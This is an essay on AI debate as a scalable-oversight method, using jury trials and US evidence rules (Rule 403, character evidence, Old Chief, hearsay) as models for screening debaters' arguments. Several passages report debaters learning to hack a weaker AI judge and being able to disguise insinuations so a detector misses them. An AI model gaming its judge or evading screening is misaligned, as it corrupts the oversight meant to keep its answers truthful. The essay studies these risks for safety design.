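# Courtroom Rules of Evidence and Advocacy as Models for AI Debate

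## AI debate and the jury trial compared

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge with less knowledge or ability decides between them. Researchers proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Someone who could not find the flaw in a long technical argument may still recognise it once a rival expert points it out. Jury trials similarly rely on people with no special knowledge to decide what happened after hearing two partisan advocates. Because advocates can mislead jurors, courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States have developed extensive rules about what advocates may present to a jury. AI debaters can also mislead their judge, and the law of evidence may suggest remedies.

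### How an AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game, in which two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debate judge, a human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose whatever is wrong with the other's case. The two debaters can be copies of one model, and training shifts that model towards whatever wins. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

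Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on vacation as their running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point that the judge can settle alone, without listing every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Each would have taken a better line if one existed, so Irving and colleagues treat that single line as evidence about all the others.

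The proposal in "AI Safety via Debate" depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose Alice misstates how many primes lie below some enormous number. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks a half that she has miscounted. They repeat this with smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge is an empirical matter, according to the paper.

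Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests which problems debate could settle. Suppose the judge is a fast program H that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A single agent can establish a claim q if some statement x exists with H(q, x) = 1, which covers the problems whose answers are quick to check (the class NP). With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that Alice has a statement x that H accepts whatever the reply y. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. However, the proof lets the designer choose H to suit the problem. A human judge can't be designed this way, and the theorem doesn't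 guarantee a correct verdict if the debaters can talk the judge into error.

In one small experiment in the same paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while the debaters saw the whole digit and chose which pixels to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar picked the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name a particular wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% if not. Naming the digit in advance left the judge to choose between two digits instead of ten, which may explain part of the gap, but the procedural rule plainly mattered.

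In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate in natural language with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software certified as verbatim. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 took the debaters' place, and Michael and colleagues thought this might be because the model argued poorly.

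"Debate" can also mean methods in which several models discuss a problem and settle it by majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. Only debate before a judge resembles a trial.

### Winning and being right

A debater's reward depends only on the judge's decision, so training favours a misleading argument whenever it would sway the judge more than an honest one.

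Michael and colleagues rewarded debaters for persuading the judge, whether or not their answers were correct. A debater scored log₂(p), where p was the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, which works out to −1 at 50% and about −0.15 at 90%. The correct answer was used only to score the judge. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on training of this kind, calls the debaters "essentially trained to win" and relies on evidence as the safeguard. Debaters should back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code to run. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares a biased judge to consumers who are mistaken about their own preferences. The market stays efficient but supplies the wrong things, and a sufficiently skilled debater will likewise exploit any gap between what is true and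 what persuades.

Experiments have begun to find such gaps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker language-model judge. This raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge, that is, to win by exploiting its faults. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still lists making judges harder to hack as future work (RLAIF is training on feedback from AI judges). Human judges have faults too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues shifted people's verdicts by rewriting one side's case in manipulative styles. Debate can still be useful when the judge is exploitable, since accuracy rose in the mathematical work despite the hacking.

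The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists "good human input" as one assumption behind a safety argument built on debate. This means that human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that come up. If rules of evidence help at all, they would help meet this assumption. They would help less with what the team calls obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available, because the honest debater has nothing specific to object to.

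### How a jury trial works

In a jury trial, each party speaks through an advocate. The advocates outline their cases in opening statements and then call witnesses. The advocate who called a witness questions them first, and the opposing advocate then cross-examines them. Advocates also introduce documents and objects as exhibits. After the closing arguments, the trial judge instructs the jury on the law, including what the claimant or prosecutor has to prove and to what standard. The jurors then deliberate in private and return a verdict, usually without giving reasons.

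In a jury trial, the jury decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant shot the victim and whether he meant to. The trial judge decides questions of law, such as whether the jury may hear about the defendant's earlier convictions.

Most rulings of this kind begin when an advocate objects to a question or exhibit and states which rule they think it breaks. The trial judge sustains the objection, in which case the witness does not answer, or overrules it. If arguing over a ruling would reveal the disputed material to the jury, the lawyers do so out of its hearing, often before the trial. If the witness has already answered, the trial judge can strike the answer from the record and tell the jury to disregard it. If the harm seems impossible to correct, the trial judge can declare a mistrial, and a new jury may have to hear the case. Trial judges mostly wait for an objection before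 intervening, so the system relies on an alert opponent, much as AI debate does.

### Matching the roles

The term "judge" can be misleading here, because the judge of an AI debate does the jury's job of deciding which side is right about the facts. The basic debate game has no equivalent of a trial judge.

| In court | In AI debate |
|---|---|
| Advocate | Debater |
| Witnesses and exhibits | Quotations, links, code and other material that the debate judge can check |
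| Jury | Debate judge, either a human or a language model |
| Trial judge | Nobody in the basic game; a screener, if the designers add one |
| Verdict | The debate judge's decision, which also sets the debaters' reward |

Some of these parallels are loose. A lawyer argues but does not testify, and a lawyer's assertions are not evidence. A debater both argues and testifies, so without certified quotations or some equivalent, the judge has only the debaters' assertions to rely on.

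A lawyer also has to take the client's side. Irving and colleagues contrast this with their game, in which both debaters choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer, so nobody has to lie. But experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether the judge can tell, which makes the experiments more like trials than the original proposal was.

The largest difference is that a debate judge's decision is used, along with a great many others, to train the debaters, whereas a jury's verdict settles one case. A lawyer might stumble on a weakness once, but a model in training can meet the same weakness repeatedly until it exploits it reliably. Irving and colleagues also expected to train a model to predict human decisions and judge most of the debates, because human time is expensive.

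### The proposal to borrow from evidence law

Irving and colleagues remarked that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would inform the design of debates. Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked at OpenAI, took up the comparison in a short forum post, *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (July 2020). O'Keefe chose courts over parliaments and election campaigns because, although all three hold high-stakes arguments before human judges, courts restrict the arguments more and aim more at truth (a premise that one reader of the post questioned).

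Under American federal law, relevant evidence is admissible unless a rule excludes it, and evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. Most of the law consists of exceptions. Some are standards, under which the trial judge weighs an item's usefulness against its dangers. Others are narrower rules against particular uses, such as citing a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it, or attacking a witness over religious belief. According to O'Keefe, many of the exceptions exist because factfinders are fallible.

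He therefore suggested that designers of AI debates watch for the kinds of argument that courts have learned from long experience to distrust. He also suggested building the rules into the debate, either by training debaters not to make such arguments or by having a mediator screen them out before the judge sees them. The post reports no test of either idea. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post, called it "eminently sensible" and added that evidence law specialises in guilt and innocence and might not generalise, though he expected some lessons to carry over. His caveat is a little too narrow, since the federal rules also govern civil suits over contracts, patents and accidents, but those suits are also far more often about particular past events than about science or mathematics.

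### Where a rule can act

Both of O'Keefe's ways of building in the rules stop an argument before the judge reads it, but courts also use a remedy afterwards. Suppose Alice has no good answer about the expedited passport, so she writes that Bob lied in an earlier debate.

Lawyers owe duties to the court and risk a reprimand, a fine or professional discipline if they break them. The counterpart for an AI debater is a penalty in training. An improper remark reduces Alice's reward even if it wins her the debate, so over many debates the model should learn to stop making such remarks. Irving and colleagues proposed something similar, which was to tell the debate judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent has exposed, even if the original question then goes unanswered. But penalties apply only to detected violations, so a debater could instead learn to make the same insinuation in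 a form that the detector misses.

An exclusion rule acts between the advocate and the factfinder, stopping an item before it reaches the factfinder. In court, the trial judge excludes an answer by sustaining an objection before the witness gives it. In an AI debate, a screener, which could be a person or a model, would delete Alice's forbidden sentence and pass the rest of her turn to the debate judge. Exclusion suits written debate better than live testimony because nothing has to reach the judge until the screener releases it. The software that Michael and colleagues used already withheld how long each debater took to write. Dishonest debaters often took longer, so the judge saw neither speech until both were in. A screener can also err, and if it removes something true and useful, the debate judge may never find out.

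A rule can act on the factfinder through an instruction. An instruction to disregard tells the factfinder to give no weight to something they have heard. A limiting instruction tells the factfinder to use an item for one purpose but not another. For example, the debate judge might consider Alice's remark when deciding how far to trust Bob's unsupported word, but not when deciding how long a passport takes. Irving and colleagues also expected to have to instruct human judges, because in their game exposing one flaw is enough to beat an opponent who has made several points. They foresaw that if Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing one. An instruction leaves every argument in front of the judge, so it works only if the judge can follow it after reading them.

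## Excluding evidence that misleads more than it informs

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in American federal courts, presume that the jury should hear whatever bears on the case. But they allow a court to exclude relevant evidence when the court expects the jury to decide better without it.

### Relevance and the balancing test

Rule 401's "any tendency" test for relevance sets a low bar. Suppose a witness saw the defendant near a shop an hour before someone robbed it. Plenty of innocent people were near the shop, but the sighting makes his guilt slightly more probable, so it is relevant. Justice Souter, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), pointed out that the fact the evidence is offered to prove doesn't even have to be in dispute.

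Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute, another evidence rule or another Supreme Court rule provides otherwise (U.S. Code, *Rule 402. General Admissibility of Relevant Evidence*, 2011). Irrelevant evidence is never admissible. The trial judge does not have to find an item of evidence convincing, and a committee of judges and lawyers wants to make this explicit (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Under its proposal, the judge would ask only whether a jury could reasonably find that the item meets Rule 401.

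Rule 403 is the general exception to the rule that relevant evidence is admissible. Its current wording, given in Indiana University's *Rule 403. Excluding Relevant Evidence for Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time*, lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value. Some of these dangers concern error (unfair prejudice, confusing the issues and misleading the jury), and others concern time (delay, wasted time and needless repetition).

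The word "substantially" tilts the test towards admission, so the jury hears an item even if its danger is somewhat greater than its probative value. Under the drafters' note in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), trial judges should also consider whether a limiting instruction would work and whether the advocate could prove the point another way.

### Two kinds of unfair prejudice

The legal text *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* uses the example of a confession to distinguish unfavourable evidence from unfairly prejudicial evidence. A confession damages the defendant more than almost any other evidence, but nobody thinks that is a reason to exclude it. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when the jury cannot evaluate it rationally, which can happen in two ways.

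The jury may decide on an improper ground. Suppose jurors learn that a man on trial for theft once beat his neighbour badly. They may conclude that he belongs in prison whether or not he stole anything. Even if they think him no more likely to be a thief than before, they may care less about convicting him wrongly. The advisory committee's note to Rule 403 describes this danger, unfair prejudice, as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one.

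The jury may instead ask the right question but give the item too much weight. Jurors might reason, correctly, that a man who has stolen before is more likely to have stolen this time, but then treat the earlier theft as close to proof. In a 1948 case that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Old Chief*, Justice Jackson wrote that courts exclude a defendant's bad character because it is said to "weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant.

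The two problems need different remedies. Better information about how often past thieves steal again could help jurors who overestimate the connection, but not jurors who want to punish the defendant for what he did to his neighbour.

### When a factfinder does better without an item

A factfinder who gives a piece of evidence somewhat too much weight may still be better off seeing it. A worked example shows how large the mistake has to be before excluding the evidence helps.

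The usual measure of the strength of an item of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the item if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a debate judge thinks Alice's answer has a 0.5 probability of being right, or odds of 1 to 1, and Alice then presents an item with a true likelihood ratio of 2. The correct odds are now 2 to 1, a probability of 0.667. A judge who treats the ratio as 10 arrives at odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 0.909.

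Squared error gives a way to compare these beliefs. It is the square of the gap between the judge's belief and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if Alice is right and 0 if she is wrong. Let p be the correct belief given the item and q the judge's actual belief. The expected squared error is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the loss from holding a belief other than the correct one. The second is the uncertainty that remains however well the judge reads the item.

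| What happens to the item | Judge's belief | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads it correctly | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| The judge never sees it | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| The judge treats the ratio as 10 | 0.909 | 0.281 |

In this case, excluding the item is better than letting the judge misread it. But exclusion still leaves the judge's belief 0.167 too low, so a misreading does more harm only if it pushes the belief more than 0.167 too high, to above 0.833, which requires a perceived ratio above 5. A judge who doubles the item's true strength and treats the ratio as 4 is still better off seeing it.

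A factfinder who weighs evidence correctly never gains from exclusion. For that factfinder q equals p, so the first term is zero and no other belief has a lower expected error. This also follows without the algebra, because a careful factfinder can ignore any item they would do better without. The case for exclusion therefore depends on factfinders making mistakes.

The more informative an item really is, the larger the judge's mistake about it must be to justify excluding it. If the judge starts at a probability of 0.5 and the item's true likelihood ratio is L, exclusion is better when the ratio the judge perceives exceeds (3L − 1)/(3 − L), provided L is below 3.

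| True likelihood ratio | Exclusion wins if the judge perceives a ratio above |
|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 13 |
| 3 or more | no value is high enough |

In the last row, an item with a true ratio of 3 should move the judge from 0.5 to 0.75. Excluding it leaves the judge 0.25 too low, while overweighting it leaves the judge at most 0.25 too high, even if the judge becomes certain. An item that carries no information, however, can only do harm. Exclusion is therefore mainly a remedy for weak evidence that looks strong, which is roughly what Rule 403 targets by comparing an item's danger with its probative value.

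These thresholds depend on the judge's starting probability. For an item with a true ratio of 2, the threshold is 3.5 if the judge starts at 0.2 and 11 if the judge starts at 0.8, because a judge who is already confident has less room to overshoot.

They also depend on using squared error. A judge who only has to pick a winner would choose Alice at either 0.667 or 0.909, so the misreading can do harm only when there is evidence on the other side. Suppose Bob has an item that favours his answer by 4 to 1. The two items together put the odds on Alice at 1 to 2, so the judge should pick Bob. A judge who reads Alice's item as 10 to 1 gets odds of 2.5 to 1 and picks Alice, who is right only a third of the time. Excluding her item would lead the judge to pick Bob.

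The danger is greater in a criminal trial because the law treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. If proof beyond reasonable doubt meant a probability of 0.9, the misreading in the example would lead to the conviction of a defendant with a one-in-three chance of being innocent. In *Proof and Prejudice*, Lewis (1989) argued that the constitutional demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt also applies to the rules of evidence, so they must not make convictions less reliable. Rule 403 favours admitting evidence, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

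The example covers the risk that jurors give evidence too much weight, but not the risk that they convict on improper grounds. A jury might correctly believe that the probability of guilt is 0.667 and convict anyway because the defendant is a violent man, so excluding evidence can be useful even when jurors estimate probabilities accurately.

It also leaves out what a factfinder can learn from an advocate's silence. Suppose Alice would find her item 60% of the time if her answer is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, and always presents it when she has it. If she presents nothing, a judge who understands this should lower the probability that she is right from 0.5 to 0.36. A rule that excludes such items removes this information too, because Alice would be silent whether or not she had the item. Averaged over debates with and without the item, exclusion is now better only if the judge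 thinks the item is more than about 8 times as likely to be found when Alice is right as when she is wrong, instead of 5 times. That assumes the judge interprets silence correctly, which is doubtful if the same judge misreads the item.

### Character and prior convictions

Federal law has a specific rule for character evidence in addition to Rule 403. *Rule 404*, whose current text is available from Counsel Stack, bars evidence of a person's character when an advocate offers it to prove that the person acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. Rule 404(b) applies the same ban to evidence of other crimes and acts that an advocate uses to establish character. The ban has exceptions, and an advocate can still use other acts for other purposes, such as proving intent or identity.

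Klein (2020), in *Obviate!*, explains the ban as a response to jurors giving character evidence too much weight. Jurors are likely to assume that people have stable traits that invariably determine what they do. Character predicts behaviour to some extent, so the true likelihood ratio is above 1, but jurors who make this assumption will treat the ratio as much larger than it is.

Klein's main example shows how difficult it is to separate the forbidden purpose from the permitted ones. In 2011 a federal jury convicted Nicolas Gomez of offences connected with a conspiracy to distribute cocaine. The prosecution had recordings of a known supplier talking to someone called "Guero". Gomez said Guero was his brother-in-law. To show that Guero was Gomez, the prosecution told the jury about a small quantity of cocaine in trousers in Gomez's bedroom. The trial judge allowed this as proof of identity.

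But the cocaine could identify Gomez only through his character. The jury had to reason that a man with some cocaine is the sort of man who deals in it, and so is more likely to be the dealer on the recordings. If Guero had described an unusual wrapper in the recorded calls and the cocaine in the bedroom had come in the same wrapper, it would have linked Gomez to the calls without any inference about his character. A divided panel of the court of appeals upheld the trial judge's decision, but in 2014 the full court ruled that the judge had erred.

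Prior convictions raise a further problem because they bear on two questions. In *Multi-Relevant Evidence in Criminal Cases*, Colb describes a defendant on trial for robbery who has an earlier conviction for grand larceny. Jurors may treat the conviction as a reason to doubt his testimony, but not as evidence that he is a robber. Colb notes that most exclusionary rules forbid a particular inference from the evidence rather than the evidence itself, so courts often admit the conviction with a limiting instruction, and jurors find such instructions hard to follow.

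Rule 609, which governs the use of convictions to attack a witness's truthfulness, shows that lawmakers can choose where to set the balance between how much evidence informs and how much it misleads.

| Conviction | When the jury hears about it |
|---|---|
| Felony of a witness who is not the defendant in a criminal case | Unless the danger substantially outweighs the probative value (Rule 403) |
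| Felony of a defendant who testifies | Only if the probative value outweighs the prejudicial effect |
| Crime whose elements include dishonesty or a false statement | Always |
| Any conviction when more than ten years have passed since conviction or release, whichever is later | Only if the probative value substantially outweighs the prejudicial effect |

The row on testifying defendants may soon change. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the advisory committee on evidence, reported in May 2026 that many trial courts had misapplied the test by admitting convictions similar to the crime charged. Jurors are most tempted to misuse a conviction when it resembles the charge. Appeals seldom correct the error, because a defendant can appeal such a ruling only after taking the stand. The committee voted 7–2 to require that a conviction's probative value "substantially" outweigh its prejudicial effect.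 The committee above it approved the change unanimously and recommended that the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, approve it too, according to a September report (U.S. Courts, 2026). Under the U.S. Courts timetable, the amendment would take effect on December 1, 2027, but it could be delayed or withdrawn. A separate amendment, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered for December 2026, concerns Rule 801 and does not affect the rules on character or convictions.

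### Replacing a prejudicial detail

A court can exclude inflammatory evidence without excluding the fact it supports if the advocate can prove that fact with less inflammatory evidence. *Old Chief* is the leading case on when a court should require this substitution.

Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight in which someone fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, with using a firearm in a violent crime, and with violating the federal ban on gun possession by people with felony convictions. For the last charge, they had to prove that he had a felony conviction, and his was for an assault causing serious bodily injury. Old Chief feared that jurors who heard about one assault would assume he had committed another, so he offered to concede that he had a qualifying conviction if the jury was not told what it was for.

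The prosecutor refused and showed the jury the record, which named the victim and stated that the assault had caused serious injury. The jury found Old Chief guilty on every count. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by five votes to four, holding that the trial judge should have accepted the concession and excluded the record.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority had to decide how to measure the record's probative value. It held that a trial judge may compare an item of evidence with the available substitutes. If a substitute proves the point equally well with less danger, the judge should discount the original item's value before weighing it against its danger. The majority rejected the alternative of considering each item's value and danger in isolation, because an advocate could then always lead with the most inflammatory version of a point, knowing that the worst outcome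 was having to fall back on a milder one.

In the terms of the worked example, Old Chief's concession settled whether he had a prior felony conviction. The name of the crime then had a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that question, and any further effect it had on the jury was error.

The majority was careful not to give defendants a general right to keep out damaging evidence by conceding the point it would prove. It defended at length letting prosecutors tell the full story. A detailed account of a shooting can establish who fired, why, and with what intent, while a bare admission proves a single point. Detail also helps jurors accept the responsibility of sending someone to prison. If a prosecutor in a gun case produces no gun, jurors may hold it against the prosecution, and a sudden switch from testimony to an agreed statement may leave them wondering what the lawyers are hiding. None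 of these reasons applied to Old Chief's criminal record, because it was not part of the story of the fight.

Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, did not accept that revealing the name and basic nature of an earlier crime was "unfairly" prejudicial in such a case. She also objected to letting a defendant force the government to accept a concession. The gun law makes an earlier conviction part of the offence, which partly supports her objection. But the law treats all qualifying felonies alike, so the prosecution did not need those details to prove that part of the offence.

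A bare statement is not always an adequate substitute. Some courts have tried a similar compromise under Rule 609, telling the jury only that the defendant has a felony conviction. The committee note to the proposed amendment, which U.S. Courts published with the September report, criticises this practice. Fraud and assault convictions differ greatly in how much they help jurors decide whether to believe a witness, and jurors who know only that there was a felony cannot tell how much weight to give it.

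Gruesome photographs of a murder victim raise the same issue of substitutes. If both sides agree that the victim died of stab wounds and disagree only about who held the knife, a close-up of the wounds doesn't help settle that question. A diagram or a doctor's testimony would establish the cause of death just as well. But if the defendant claims that he struck once in self-defence, a photograph of thirty wounds may be the best evidence in the case. The photograph is equally disturbing in both cases, but its probative value depends on what the sides dispute.

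### What would show that jurors overweight it

The judges in these cases reasoned from experience of trials. Justice Jackson defended the ban on character evidence by appealing to "practical experience". The *Old Chief* majority cited earlier cases and law review articles, not experiments, to support its account of how jurors react to missing evidence. *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) treats the *Old Chief* opinion as a picture of the jury and examines the empirical research agenda that follows from it.

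Showing that jurors give evidence too much weight requires an estimate of how much weight it deserves. Suppose an experimenter shows two groups of mock jurors the same trial but tells only one group about the defendant's earlier conviction. If that group returns guilty verdicts more often, the earlier conviction affected them, but they may not have given it too much weight. An earlier conviction carries some information, so a careful juror would respond to it too.

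Photographs offer a cleaner test. If both sides agree on how the victim died, a picture of the body should not change anyone's belief about who did it, so any increase in convictions is a mistake. Either kind of prejudice could cause that increase. Jurors might have become more confident that the defendant was the killer, or less willing to risk letting a killer go. Asking each juror for a probability of guilt as well as a verdict would help to distinguish the two. If the photographs increased convictions but left the probabilities unchanged, the jurors had lowered their standard of proof.

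### The opponent's record in an AI debate

Alice's claim that Bob lied in an earlier debate is the closest counterpart to a prior conviction. In the basic game, the claim's true likelihood ratio is 1, so a flat ban would not deprive the judge of any useful information. The debaters can be copies of one model, in which case Bob's record is also Alice's. And if the experimenter randomly assigns one debater the wrong answer, a history of arguing for falsehoods reflects the assignments.

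The record could be informative if the debaters were different models that chose their own answers. But training would probably reduce its value. For the remark to have a ratio of 2, debaters with the right answer must make it twice as often as debaters with the wrong one. If the remark wins debates and anyone can make it, both kinds of debater will learn to make it at every opportunity. The ratio then falls to 1, while the judge may keep reacting as before. The same applies to any persuasive move that a debater with a false answer can make just as easily. Items that are harder to produce for a false answer, such as a verbatim quotation that settles the question, keep more of their value.

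A ban of this kind should not cover what Bob does in the current debate. If he misquotes the source, Alice can correct him without making any claim about what sort of debater he is. The judge can check her correction, which removes support for his answer.

### Vivid harms

In a debate, describing an irrelevant harm can sway the judge the way a gruesome photograph sways a jury. Suppose the question is whether a hospital's infusion pump can deliver the wrong dose after a restart. Alice says that it can and describes a child dying of an overdose. The description has no bearing on how the software behaves, but it may still win her the debate, because the judge may feel that wrongly trusting the pump would be worse than wrongly doubting it. The judge would then be deciding on an improper ground, and a debater could defend almost any false alarm the same way.

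If the question were whether the hospital should use the pump, the severity of an overdose would be highly relevant. A screener therefore needs a precise question before it can rule on relevance. Designers could also ask the debate judge only for the probability of a fault and let the hospital decide how much risk to accept.

The reasoning in *Old Chief* suggests substitution, a milder remedy than deletion. If Bob concedes that an overdose could kill a child, Alice's description is no longer needed to prove it, and the screener could replace it with a sentence recording the concession. The majority's argument about incentives is stronger in AI debate than in court. An advocate might not notice that leading with the most inflammatory version carries no penalty, but training would tend to teach a debater to do it. A screener that compared each passage with a plainer substitute would remove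 the advantage.

The argument for telling the full story is weaker in AI debate, because the judge does not need the resolve to send anyone to prison. The concern about gaps still applies, since a judge who sees that the screener has cut something may guess what it was. A replacement sentence leaves the judge less to guess about.

Rules that exclude particular items of evidence would miss some kinds of manipulation. For example, the manipulative styles that Liu and colleagues tested can appear in every sentence of an argument.

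Trial judges must estimate by intuition how informative an item is and how strongly jurors will react to it, but debate designers can measure both. On questions with known answers, a designer can find the true ratio by counting how often debaters with right and wrong answers produce a given kind of item. To find the perceived ratio, the designer can show the same debate to some judges with the item and to others without it. Designers would need to update these figures as the debaters learn, for the same reason that applies to attacks on an opponent's record.

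### When exclusion hurts the honest side

Suppose the question is whether a drug reduces deaths from heart disease. Alice, who has the wrong answer, cites a clinical trial that found a large benefit. Neither Bob nor the judge can examine the patients' records. Bob points out that the lead researcher fabricated data in two earlier trials, and he links to the retraction notices.

Bob's point is a clear case of character evidence. It uses a person's earlier acts to suggest that she did the same thing again, so a screener applying the main ban in Rule 404 would remove it. Yet it may be the best evidence available. Suppose the judge gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.8 after reading about the trial, and the retractions truly favour Bob's answer by 6 to 1. The retractions should lower the probability of Alice's answer to 0.4, and the judge should pick Bob. If they are excluded, the judge stays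 at 0.8 and picks Alice. A judge who overreacted and treated them as favouring Bob by 30 to 1 would end up at 0.12 and still pick Bob. The expected squared error is also lower with the overreaction (0.32) than with exclusion (0.40).

A court would handle this better than a screener that simply bans character evidence, because the law makes an exception for evidence about a witness's truthfulness. As Klein notes, Rule 404(a)(3) allows character evidence that attacks a witness's testimony, within the limits of other rules such as 609. In an AI debate, the researcher is like a witness because the judge has to take her word for the data. A debate format that banned character evidence would need a similar exception for the people and publications that debaters rely on.

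## Requiring that claims rest on sources that can be tested

The retraction notices mattered because neither Bob nor the judge could examine the researcher's data. Several rules of evidence address this problem earlier, by requiring the advocate to show, before the jury hears a claim, that someone was in a position to know whether it was true.

### What the advocate must show first

Suppose the hospital's infusion pump does give a patient the wrong dose after a restart, and the patient's family sues. Their lawyer has a nurse's testimony, a printout of the pump's log and an engineer's testimony. A different federal rule of evidence applies to each.

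Under Rule 602, the nurse may testify only about matters she has personal knowledge of. She can say that the display read 50 millilitres an hour if she saw it, but not if she inferred the reading afterwards. The threshold is low, since the lawyer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that she saw the display, and her own testimony can be enough.

Under Rule 901, the lawyer must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the printout is what he claims it is, this pump's log from that night. The technician who downloaded it could testify, or the lawyer could describe the system that writes the logs and show that it produces accurate results. Authentication establishes only that the log is genuine, and its entries can still be wrong.

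The engineer never saw the pump fail, but Rule 602 exempts experts from the requirement of personal knowledge. Under Rule 702, the judge examines her reasoning instead. Besides her qualifications, the lawyer must show that her specialised knowledge will help the jury, that she has enough facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment of December 2023 made explicit that the trial judge must find each of these more likely than not. Some courts had admitted doubtful opinions on the theory that jurors could discount an expert with too little data. The amendment also reworded the last requirement to stop experts with a sound method from claiming more than the method supports.

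| Rule | What the advocate must show | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| 602 | The witness perceived what she describes | A reasonable jury could find it |
| 901 | The item is what the advocate claims it is | A reasonable jury could find it |
| 702 | The expert has the qualifications, data and method to support her opinion | The trial judge finds it more likely than not |

An AI debater has not seen the pump or the patient. Much of what it asserts comes from the text it was trained on, so a strict version of Rule 602 would exclude almost everything it says. An AI debater is more like the engineer. If Alice writes that pumps of this type often lose their settings, the equivalent of Rule 702 would require her to produce the failure reports and explain how she counted them.

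Lawyers also show jurors things that prove nothing by themselves, such as an animation of the pump failing. Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, calls these illustrative aids. The trial judge decides whether to allow one by applying the Rule 403 test, but considers how much the aid helps the jury understand the evidence or argument instead of its probative value. An illustrative aid is not evidence, and it stays out of the jury room unless the parties agree or the judge finds good cause. A chart that summarises thousands of log entries can be admitted as evidence under Rule 1006, which has its own conditions.

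If the jury rejects the engineer's account, the animation gives it no independent reason to find for the family. In a written debate, a judge could easily mistake an illustration for evidence, because a diagram that Alice drew may look just like one from the manufacturer's manual. A debate format could label the two differently. A screener could also remove the debaters' own diagrams before the judge's final reading, much as a court keeps illustrative aids out of the jury room.

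### Second-hand statements

Suppose the nurse never looked at the display, but a porter told her that it read 50. She has personal knowledge of what the porter said, but if the lawyer offers the porter's words to prove what the display read, they are hearsay. Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside their testimony at the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what the statement asserts is true. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute or another rule allows it.

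An out-of-court statement may be admissible for one purpose but not another. Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* gives the example of a driver who had been warned about her speed. Jurors may use the warning as proof that she knew speed was an issue, but not as proof that she was driving too fast.

Sevier (2023) explains the objection to statements like the porter's in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*. The porter has taken no oath, and the other side cannot cross-examine him. An earlier article by Sevier describes two sets of weaknesses in hearsay. The nurse may have misheard the porter or be lying about what he said, and the porter may have misread the display or lied to her.

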